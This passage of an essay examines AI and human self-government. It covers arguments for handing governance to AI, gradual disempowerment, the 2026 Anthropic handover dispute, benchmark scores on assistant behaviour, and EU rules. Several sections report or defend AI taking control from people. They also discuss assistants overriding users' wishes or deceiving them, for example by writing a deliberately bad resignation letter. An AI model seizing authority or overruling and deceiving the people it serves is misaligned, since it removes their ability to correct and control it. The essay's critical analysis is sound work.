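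In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) opened a new blog at OpenAI with James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" are enough to hold back the spirit of power. Madison meant that written limits on each branch of government achieve little unless the other branches can resist when it oversteps them. A constitutional right to switch off an AI is likewise a parchment barrier if using it would cut off people's electricity.

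Revocation may still be possible. Pilots practise landing by hand although the autopilot could usually do it, and a country could likewise pay people to keep up the skills of governing. People might also dismiss one AI and appoint another, as voters replace a party, without having to do the work of governing themselves. That would require several independent systems, a new one able to take over from the old, and voters who could tell which system was serving them badly.

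### Sparing people the trouble of thinking

Alexis de Tocqueville doubted that people could be free under a government that took care of everything for them. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he described a kind of despotism that democratic peoples should fear, for which he found no existing word. He pictured a crowd of equal and similar people, each absorbed in small pleasures and barely aware of anyone beyond family and friends. Over them stands "an immense and tutelary power", which provides for their needs, directs their work and arranges their inheritances. Tocqueville asked what remained but to spare them "all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living". He said this power would be like a parent if it prepared people for adulthood, whereas it tries to keep them children. It seldom forces anyone to act, but it keeps people from acting for themselves.

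Tocqueville expected people to combine this power with elections and to console themselves that they had chosen their own guardians. He thought this was better than having guardians they hadn't chosen, but that it didn't solve the problem. He argued that people who have given up managing their own small affairs will be bad at choosing who should manage the large ones. Pettit's remedy for domination is popular control, but if Tocqueville was right, a sufficiently helpful government destroys the abilities that popular control requires.

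*Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*, from an American taxpayers' group, uses Tocqueville to criticise OpenAI's call for a democratic process to shape AI. It argues that most questions should be left to families, churches and businesses, where people can decide for themselves and reach different answers. This would help with choices that people can make separately, such as how to educate a child, but a country can't have a different policy on air pollution for each household.

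Modern welfare states are some evidence against Tocqueville's prediction. The Danish state does a great deal for its citizens, yet Danes vote in large numbers and run many kinds of clubs and associations. But Denmark still needs Danes to teach, nurse, sit on councils and draft laws, so they get constant practice in managing common affairs. An AI government would be the first that didn't need its citizens to do this work. The trials of individual reliance on AI lasted weeks at most, so they can't show how a lifetime without such practice would affect people.

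In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill wrote that a good despot would have to be all-seeing as well as good. If such a ruler existed, he said, the result would be a man of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people".

Mill then posed a dilemma for such a ruler. If he lets people discuss public affairs freely, they will form opinions, and some will differ from his. If he gives way to them, he has become a constitutional monarch and the people are governing. If he doesn't, he has to suppress the opposition or live with permanent conflict. The AI in the example at the start of this section faces the same dilemma. It can govern without threatening anyone only as long as people go along with it. Once many of them refuse to pay a tax it has carefully worked out, it must either give up the tax or enforce it.

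The AI could also try to change people's minds. If it gave them honest reasons and they were free to reject them, it would be acting as an adviser. But an AI that controlled every ministry and could argue better than its critics might never meet much opposition, and it would be hard to tell whether people agreed with it because it was right.

### The case for handing over

Many people who work on AI nonetheless think humanity should, or will have to, let AI govern. The essayist Scott Alexander, whose argument Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*, distinguishes two views that critics treat as one. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even if this harms humans. Handoverists put human interests first but think AIs that share those interests might serve them best if they were in control. Alexander finds handoverism plausible.

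Supporters of government by AI argue first from results. According to *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), they hold that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical. They give the example of self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if statistics show the cars are safer than human drivers. The earlier example of 100 people choosing careers also supports this argument, since an honest adviser who was right more often than they were got better results.

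The car is a persuasive example because everyone agrees that crashes are bad and anyone can count them. People agree less on how to divide money between schools and care for the old, so no statistic could show that an AI had the balance right. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) responds to this difficulty in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that people should hand most high-stakes decisions to AIs that reflect on moral questions and change their values as a result, once testing has shown the AIs to be coherent and aligned. Such an AI might correct moral errors that whole societies have missed, as most once failed to see that slavery was wrong. It might also reach conclusions that the people it governs reject after careful thought, and then it would have to overrule them or wait.

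Another argument is that human rulers are worse. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* points out that people differ enormously in kindness, and that those willing to seize power are more likely than others to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous. They may also be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely in an AI. Current AI systems are cooperative and open-minded. The essay leans towards the view that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

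This argument compares two ways of seizing power, but the usual alternative to AI rule is a government that courts and voters can restrain. The comparison still has force, given the record of the twentieth century's dictators. Windows on Theory's post credits America's survival to its checks and balances, since its presidents have not all been saints or geniuses. The good behaviour of today's AI systems is also limited evidence about how an AI would rule, because none of them has governed.

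The remaining argument is that people could consent. If they understand what they are giving up and vote for it, a handover looks like self-government. In Alexander's boldest version, which Teslo (2026) quotes in *Handing over humanity*, people have satisfied themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, and he would "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". The gambling experiment suggests that wanting to hand over decisions is fairly common.

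Teslo asks where the consent of most of humanity would come from. A majority can't consent for the minority, or for people who haven't been born. Democracies accept this problem in ordinary votes because the losers can try again at the next election, but they couldn't after a permanent handover to an AI. Mill makes a similar argument in *On Liberty*. He thought the law was right not to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery, because the man would be using his freedom to give it up for good. Consent is therefore a good defence of a handover only if people can reverse it.

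Some people accept a handover to AI without liking it. A man building AI at a large company told Teslo that it wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other option once superintelligence existed. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Being Against Handoverism* that, as far as he can tell, every alternative to a handover involves something worse or would soon collapse, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. If that is right, people may have to choose between more capable AI and governing themselves, but that is no reason to think they would be free if they chose the AI.

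### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose control without deciding to give it up. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Culture has also depended on people to create and pass on songs, stories and beliefs. If AI can do all of this, these institutions will have less reason to heed people, even if no AI rebels and no dictator seizes power.

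Suppose, for example, that a government's health workers threaten to strike. Meeting their demands would cost the government 20 units and a strike would cost it 30, so it gives in. If AI and robots can do 80 per cent of the work, the same strike costs only 6 units, and the government can ignore it even though the workers still have the right to strike. Oil-rich monarchies are a partial precedent, since a ruler funded by oil has less need to bargain with taxpayers. AI could also replace the officials and soldiers who might refuse orders, which would remove another reason to keep people content.

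Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area tend to cause losses in others. As wages shrink and more income goes to firms that run on AI, those firms can spend more on lobbying, and governments that depend on them for revenue will listen. If AI systems also produce most of the news and provide much of people's companionship, they will influence what people think is worth demanding. It then becomes harder for voters to use the state to control the economy, because economic changes have already altered the state.

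Competition makes it hard to stop handing decisions to AI. An insurer that has people review every decision its AI makes will have higher costs than a rival that doesn't, and a general who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described a similar outcome in remarks reported by The Washington Times (2025). He imagined that AI models could "kind of accidentally take over the world" because society would have to rely on them without being able to understand what they were doing.

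One objection is that people don't need to be useful to have power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in most democracies are afraid to offend them, because they vote and own property. Everyone could be in that position if AI made them rich. This shows that people can lose their jobs without losing their influence. But pensioners' votes count because officials, judges and soldiers enforce election results and property rights, and these people have parents of their own, which gives them some reason to care how pensioners are treated. If AI replaced the officials, judges and soldiers, pensioners' power would depend on how somebody had built the AI.

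Other critics say that people with trustworthy AI advisers would see the danger coming, because they could ask what a policy would do to human influence in twenty years and reject it if the answer was bad. That would prevent disasters that people fail to notice, but not those they notice and can't stop. Each insurer could get excellent advice about where the industry was heading and still lose customers if it alone kept its human reviewers. Laws and treaties sometimes solve such problems. Countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, for example, but they did so when cheap substitutes were within reach.

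The Windows on Theory post argues that markets are unlikely to force people to cede control, because an economy is ultimately about what human beings value. People may keep paying for human teachers or musicians even when machines are better. This holds as long as people have most of the money. It is less clear what happens if firms with hardly any human staff make most purchases, for their own purposes.

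Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in a lecture that people who expect AI to displace humanity have overestimated how fast this would happen (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He said that if someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment and far less human control than there is. This is a fair criticism of their timing, but it is weaker evidence about where things will end up, because firms may keep people on mainly while AI still needs their help. Ball conceded that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window".

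Finally, someone might ask why losing influence is bad if people live well. In a comment on *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, a reader imagines that AIs gain legal rights and gradually and lawfully acquire most of the wealth, political power and status, while human beings survive and thrive. Kramer would probably object little if the AIs left people alone. Pettit would object that people could no longer stop the AIs from interfering. His objection is more convincing here than it was for the perfect AI, because these AIs have strange goals of their own and only habit and law would keep them considering people's interests.

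### The public dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026 Mills reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited people familiar with internal discussions and connected this view with past remarks by Amodei, the company's chief executive. In February Amodei had said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson said that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

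Executives at other companies had already spoken against a handover, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei answered the same day that people should not "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he thought so. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, where possible efficiency doesn't justify giving up self-determination. He complained that Axios had blurred the difference between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its reporting. *Anthropic CEO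 pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

Readers of Amodei's earlier work disagree about his denial. Mowshowitz found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements and thought the original report uncharitable, since anyone who uses an AI to write software lets it make some decisions. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei did not address his previous remarks.

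Amodei and his rivals publicly say much the same thing about who should govern. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further, giving human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These statements don't show what the companies will do when a limit would cost them money.

Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is sound, and it answers the charge that anyone who wants self-driving cars wants AI to rule. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests that enough tasks can amount to governing. An AI that assesses one benefit claim is doing a task. If AIs assess every claim, draft the rules for claims and advise the minister on the budget, and no official could do any of this without them, they largely determine how people live, even though a human still signs the papers.

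Human control can also mean different things for different decisions. Nobody can approve each braking decision a self-driving car makes, but people can decide whether to license the car and can withdraw the licence if it proves dangerous. A judge has time to consider each decision to imprison someone, and the prisoner is owed reasons from a person who can answer for those reasons.

If the law treated a governing AI as the author of its decisions, no person would have to answer for them, and the people who built and deployed it could blame it for the harm they had done.

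## Can AI be designed and regulated to protect people's choices?

No AI governs a country yet, but developers already decide how much thinking an AI assistant leaves to its users. Lawmakers have also begun to limit how AI may influence people.

### Assistants that ask questions

Koralus wants developers to model AI assistants on a good philosophy tutor. The tutor has a view but doesn't try to win the student over to it. She makes sure he has considered the main questions, so that his opinion doesn't depend on ignoring them. They may still disagree at the end, and that needn't mean that either has failed.

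If the nurse asked such an assistant whether to become a teacher, it might ask whether she would still want to leave nursing if she could give up night shifts. It would have to choose its questions carefully, because a hundred would leave her unable to decide. Koralus proposes that it draw on "inquiry complexes", structured sets of questions that communities have learned to ask about a subject. The nurse would decide which communities to join.

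The AI assistant might learn of the nurse's doubts before any person did. Koralus therefore demands enough privacy to protect freedom of thought. This is a higher standard than freedom of expression requires, because people who fear exposure may censor themselves even while deliberating. The nurse should also own the assistant, so that no company or government could change its settings or cut her off. This will be hard while the most capable models run in companies' data centres. Koralus suggests storing a user's questions separately from the model that processes them, and admits that the technical problems are significant.

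Koralus reports no trial of such an assistant, but two earlier experiments tested parts of the idea. Valdemar Danry and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether statements on divisive subjects were logically sound. People spotted more flawed statements when an AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it just gave the explanation. But the AI in this experiment was always right, and it is much harder to write a helpful question when the answer isn't known, as when someone is deciding whether to leave nursing.

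Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI, for example by having them make their own decision before they saw its recommendation. People using these designs followed the AI's mistakes less often than people who saw its recommendation and an explanation straight away. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy hard thinking. A developer who trains an assistant on users' approval would therefore tend to remove the features that protect users' judgement.

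Neither experiment shows that people make better decisions about their own lives when they use an assistant that asks questions. The education trials described earlier are only slightly more encouraging. Hints did not harm pupils, but prompts to reflect led to fewer revisions than direct advice.

### Protecting judgement at work

Many professionals use decision-support AI, which recommends a diagnosis or a loan and leaves the decision to a person. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue that using it can damage someone's autonomy in one field without affecting the rest of her life. They divide autonomy in a field into competence and authenticity. Competence includes sensing when one may be wrong. Authenticity requires at least the ability to notice a change in one's values and judge whether it fits who one is. Like Sharma and colleagues, they accept that some skills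 can be lost without harm.

Radiologists learn to recognise when a patient's breathing will spoil a scan, but AI systems rarely give similar signs that an output may be wrong. Explaining a system's output generally doesn't make people better at rejecting its errors. Buijsman and colleagues propose warnings instead, such as an alert when a case looks unlike the system's training data.

Suppose a program is right in 76 of 80 ordinary cases and 14 of 20 unusual ones, while a doctor working alone is right 80 per cent of the time in both. If she always follows the program, she gets 90 of the 100 cases right. If a warning identifies the unusual cases and she decides those herself, she gets 92. Without the warning, she might choose 20 cases at random to decide herself and get only 88. But the warning helps only while she keeps her skill. If years of following the program reduce her accuracy to 65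 per cent, she will get 89 right even with the warning, fewer than if she always followed the program.

This is why Buijsman and colleagues also recommend regular practice without AI, and separate tasks for people and machines. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, a radiologist and an AI examined each scan independently, and the hospital followed up if either flagged a possible tumour. This method found more cancers than two radiologists did, with less work. By contrast, consultants' problem-solving was 23 per cent worse in one study when a language model had written the first draft of their reports. The screening trial measured detection, so it doesn't show that radiologists who work this way keep their skills for longer.

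Employers and regulators can also stop professionals from using their own judgement without changing the software. An American system called NarxCare estimates whether patients who ask for opioids are addicted. Doctors are formally allowed to overrule it, but those who prescribe more than it advises can attract suspicion and risk losing their licences.

Authenticity is harder to protect because people may not notice that their opinions have changed. In an experiment that Buijsman and colleagues describe, participants wrote about social media with the help of an assistant biased for or against it, and their stated views moved towards the assistant's position. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30 per cent when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues suggest "positive friction", such as a pause that prompts users to reflect, but say researchers still need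 to find out how well it works.

### How researchers test assistants

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, tested 25 language models on six kinds of behaviour that the researchers think support people's agency. They used a language model to write thousands of imaginary requests and kept 500 for each behaviour. Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked every reply out of ten, subtracting points for specified faults. In one example, a student wanted help understanding a statistical result without being given the explanation. A reply with guiding questions scored ten, and one that explained the result scored zero.

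| Behaviour | What happens in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request leaves out something crucial | 24.2% |
| Avoid manipulating values | The user has an odd priority, such as palindromes, that conflicts with money or another ordinary benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A long paragraph contains one false statement | 39.6% |
| Leave important decisions to the user | The user asks the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
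| Encourage learning | A student asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | The user proposes that the model become, say, a boyfriend or financial adviser | 33.0% |

Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, scoring 25.1 per cent. They scored 59.5 per cent for leaving important decisions to users, while xAI's scored 17.8 per cent. Newer models weren't reliably better. Several asked far more clarifying questions than their predecessors, but Claude's score for social boundaries fell from around 90 per cent in the 3.5 models to between 12 and 24 per cent in the Claude 4 models.

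The six behaviours don't all support autonomy in the same way. A model that withholds an answer because a student asked it to is following an instruction, while a model that declines to make a life decision for a user who asked it to is resisting one. xAI's models did well on the tests that mostly reward doing what the user wants and badly on the two that require pushing back, a difference that an average of all six would hide. The test of manipulation is also questionable. If someone wants to choose a job because its salary is a palindrome, an assistant that openly points out that another job pays much more is giving her a reason rather than bypassing her judgement.

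People disagree about these things too. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, o3's marks agreed with the average human rating at 0.58, while individual raters agreed with the average of the others at only 0.32. This suggests that o3 is a reasonable stand-in for the average rater, though the average rater could still be wrong.

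Each test is a single message in English from an imaginary user. The benchmark can't detect an assistant that gradually becomes the only one a person consults, and it doesn't measure whether people's judgement improves afterwards. Sturgeon and colleagues call it a diagnostic tool and discourage developers from trying to maximise the score. The models it covers are well over a year old.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

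On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values, including human agency (OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

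Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage of the spec that matters most for autonomy. OpenAI doesn't want a model to follow instructions only literally or to seek immediate approval, but it also doesn't want the model to decide privately what someone "really" wants, "risking paternalism or worse". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may point out that she could regret it and help her think. It may not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has already made. Mowshowitz concludes that the model should warn people against foolish choices but let them make those choices. This limit is sensible, and Sunstein's choice engines would need it too.

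Anthropic published a constitution for Claude of about eighty pages in January 2026. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) describes it as relying more on ethical reasoning than on prohibitions. Anthropic asks Claude in the constitution to encourage independent thinking, to be wary of promoting its own views, and to accept the kinds of reliance a person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. Anthropic also asks Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. This is meant to preserve the safeguard that soldiers and officials provide when they refuse unlawful orders.

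Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier for outsiders to check, and users can plan around them, which is what Hayek valued in law. A model with good judgement might do better in situations the rules don't cover, but a user would find it harder to show that it had broken a promise. On the nurse's decision, both companies' documents broadly recommend informing her, raising what she may have missed, and leaving the choice to her.

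Both companies can rewrite these documents whenever they like. OpenAI acknowledges that its live models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Both companies also depend on customers, and customers in Anthropic's own study tended to approve of conversations that put their judgement at risk. The promises are useful mainly because they give researchers something definite to test the models against.

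### When an assistant resists its user

Laukkonen and colleagues, some of whom work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They suggest that an assistant with a long memory could put a user's lasting projects ahead of her impulses, and sometimes resist a short-term wish that conflicts with her stated goals. They also warn that this could become paternalism if the system has hidden values and justifies its pressure as kindness.

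They answer by distinguishing "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". A client asks a lawyer for advice because the lawyer knows more, but the client still decides. Similarly, a user could authorise an assistant to hold her to her own aims, while someone who preferred plain obedience could choose a different system.

Consent answers the charge of paternalism in simple cases. Paternalism means interfering with someone *against her will* for her own good. If the smoker who keeps postponing her attempt to quit tells her assistant not to order cigarettes, it isn't being paternalistic when it refuses to order them the next day. But suppose she says a month later that she has thought it over and would rather smoke. The assistant can't easily tell whether this is the craving she wanted help with or a genuine change of mind. If it always obeys her latest request, it can't help her quit,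 but if it never does, she can't change her mind. A delay she agreed to in advance is a reasonable compromise, like the 24 hours' notice in Pettit's example of the drinks cupboard.

If the nurse hasn't consented beforehand, much depends on how the assistant resists. Suppose she asks it to decide whether she should resign, and it replies with questions. She may find this irritating, but she can ask a friend or another assistant, so it has hardly interfered with her. It would be much worse if the assistant agreed to write her resignation letter and deliberately wrote a bad one, because that would deceive her. A refusal is also more serious when she has fewer alternatives. If one company's assistant handled all job applications, its refusal to help her leave nursing would work much like a ban.

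Laukkonen and colleagues leave open what an AI should do when its view of someone's long-term good contradicts what she says she wants. For a competent adult making a lawful choice about her own life, the best policy is probably the one OpenAI describes, in which the assistant can warn her but doesn't overrule her. The assistant can be wrong about her, and a warning does her little harm because she still makes the decision. The case for resisting a person's stated wishes is stronger for children and for people in an acute crisis.

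### Groups that deliberate with AI

AI can also help people reason together. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) built a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to find common ground on issues such as immigration and the minimum wage. Each member of a small British group privately wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several statements that might express the group's view, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system then combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, to choose a statement. Members criticised the statement, and the system revised it.

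More than 5,000 people took part in the research, and they preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Groups were less divided after the process, and the revised statements took account of minority criticisms instead of just repeating the majority's view. But the group members never spoke to one another, and nobody checked their facts. They may have learned what others thought without having to defend their own reasons, and defending one's reasons is a large part of what people usually mean by deliberation.

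People have since used similar tools outside the laboratory. In early 2025 nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county proposed ideas for the area's future and voted on one another's, and AI helped to summarise the results. The exercise reached far more people than a town meeting could, but it had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether anyone's judgement improved. In a German survey experiment, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch (2025) found that people were less willing to join a discussion if AI would help to run it. If those people stay away, the agreement that AI finds won't include their views.

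AI companies have also asked the public what rules their models should follow. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a project in which about 1,000 Americans drafted principles for one of Anthropic's models. The resulting model showed less social bias and did equally well on standard tests. OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world and changed parts of its Model Spec that they disagreed with, but rejected some of their proposals as too risky. The companies decided which proposals to accept, so the public was consulted but did not control the rules.

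### The EU's bans

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, goes further and prohibits some kinds of influence. Its ban on manipulation covers an AI system only if it meets all these conditions:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Their aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
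3. Someone therefore takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A related ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only if significant harm is likely. The Act's preamble excludes lawful medical treatment, such as psychotherapy, and says that ordinary lawful advertising isn't harmful manipulation in itself.

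The hospital's practice of sending the nurse photographs of frightened patients when she is exhausted could well meet the first three conditions if an AI system chose the pictures and the timing. But it would probably be lawful under this ban, because staying in a decent job is probably not "significant harm", and the Act protects people only from being manipulated into such harm. The preamble counts harm that builds up over time, so the ban might cover a recommender system that slowly drew someone into an addiction, although it would be difficult to prove what caused the addiction.

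The ban on social scoring applies to companies as well as governments. It covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score leads to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. For example, a city couldn't use a score based on parking fines to refuse someone a nursery place. A lender may still use someone's repayment record to decide on a loan. Because the Act regulates AI systems, it wouldn't cover a simple blacklist like China's.

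The bans have applied since February 2025, and since August 2025 national authorities have been able to fine offenders up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €7 billion. But deterrence depends on the chance of detection. If a manipulative design earned that company €1 billion and had a 5 per cent chance of bringing the maximum fine, the expected penalty would be only €350 million. Violations are hard to detect when every user sees something different, and many member states missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities responsible for detecting them.

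Governments kept considerable freedom for themselves in the EU's AI Act. It doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, but allows exceptions, such as searching for a missing person, preventing a terrorist attack or finding a suspect in a serious crime. These uses normally need approval from a court or an independent authority.

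### Freedom of thought

International law offers an older and stronger protection in Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), which gives everyone freedom of thought, conscience and religion. States may restrict how people act on their beliefs, for reasons such as public safety, but they may not restrict thought itself, even in an emergency. In a 2021 report to the United Nations, Ahmed Shaheed, then its special rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, wrote that freedom of thought includes the right not to reveal one's thoughts, not to be punished for them, and not to have them impermissibly altered.

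It is hard to say which ways of altering thoughts are impermissible. The European Court of Human Rights faced a version of this question in two Greek cases about religious conversion. In *Kokkinakis v. Greece* (1993), it ruled for a Jehovah's Witness whom Greece had convicted of proselytism, because the Greek courts hadn't shown that he used improper means. In *Larissis v. Greece* (1998), it upheld the convictions of air force officers for trying to convert airmen under their command, but not for trying to convert civilians. The airmen could not easily walk away from a superior officer, so the same preaching put more pressure on them than on civilians.

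By this reasoning, an AI that argues for a political party doesn't violate anyone's freedom of thought just by arguing well. It would be more concerning if the AI came from an employer or a benefits office, or if it hid its purpose from someone who depended on it. The right to freedom of thought has no exceptions, so courts have to define it narrowly, or every effective advertisement would violate it. It binds states directly but companies only through the laws states pass, so it protects people better against a government that scans their private conversations with an assistant than against the company that runs the assistant.

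### Regulators, firms and decentralised AI

Any regulator strong enough to discipline a large AI company could misuse its power. Phrases such as "appreciably impairing" leave officials wide discretion, and a government might describe its opponents' campaigning as manipulation. Regulation can also give a government control over AI's values. Chinese law, as Laukkonen and colleagues note, requires generative AI to conform to the "core socialist values" set by the Communist Party. Officials in a democracy may also use legal powers to pressure a developer, as the American government did when it tried to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms.

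Leaving AI companies unregulated also puts people's choices at risk. A company can't imprison its users, but it can change what an assistant tells hundreds of millions of people without asking any of them. Users can leave, which limits the company's power, but only if they notice the change and have a better alternative. Regulation therefore needs to limit companies' influence without handing it to governments. A law that requires companies to disclose what they train an assistant to promote, and to let independent researchers test it, gives officials much less control over opinion than a law about which answers are acceptable. Courts can then judge specific deceptive methods, much as they already judge fraud. This won't stop a government that ignores its courts, but such a government doesn't need an AI law to coerce people.

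Koralus would rather spread the power out, as would Laukkonen and colleagues. If people owned their assistants and could choose among many, no single company or ministry could influence everyone at once. Decentralisation would also make manipulation by outsiders less profitable. Koralus points out that businesses already pay for help with appearing in ChatGPT's answers, and that the more people rely on the same criteria, the more a manipulator gains by exploiting those criteria. Laukkonen and colleagues expect most experiments to use open-weight models, which anybody can download and modify, while companies with closed models would need to let communities adapt them.

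People can remove a downloadable model's safeguards, and the developer can't recall it if it proves harmful. Police can download one as easily as dissidents can. Thousands of assistants adapted from a few base models may also share the same faults, so there may be less diversity than there seems to be. Privacy makes these faults harder to discover. If an assistant runs on the nurse's own computer and nobody else can see her conversations, companies can't exploit them, but this also prevents auditors from finding out whether the assistant is misleading her.

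Control by a community is also different from control by each of its members. The elders who expel girls for seeking an education could adapt an assistant to their own values and give it to every family. This would respect the community's differences from other communities, but it would keep the girls from questions they might want to ask. Laukkonen and colleagues want both individuals and communities to be able to choose their systems' goals, but in this case the two aims conflict. To have a choice, the girls need access to an assistant that their elders don't control, and somebody outside the community may have to guarantee that access.
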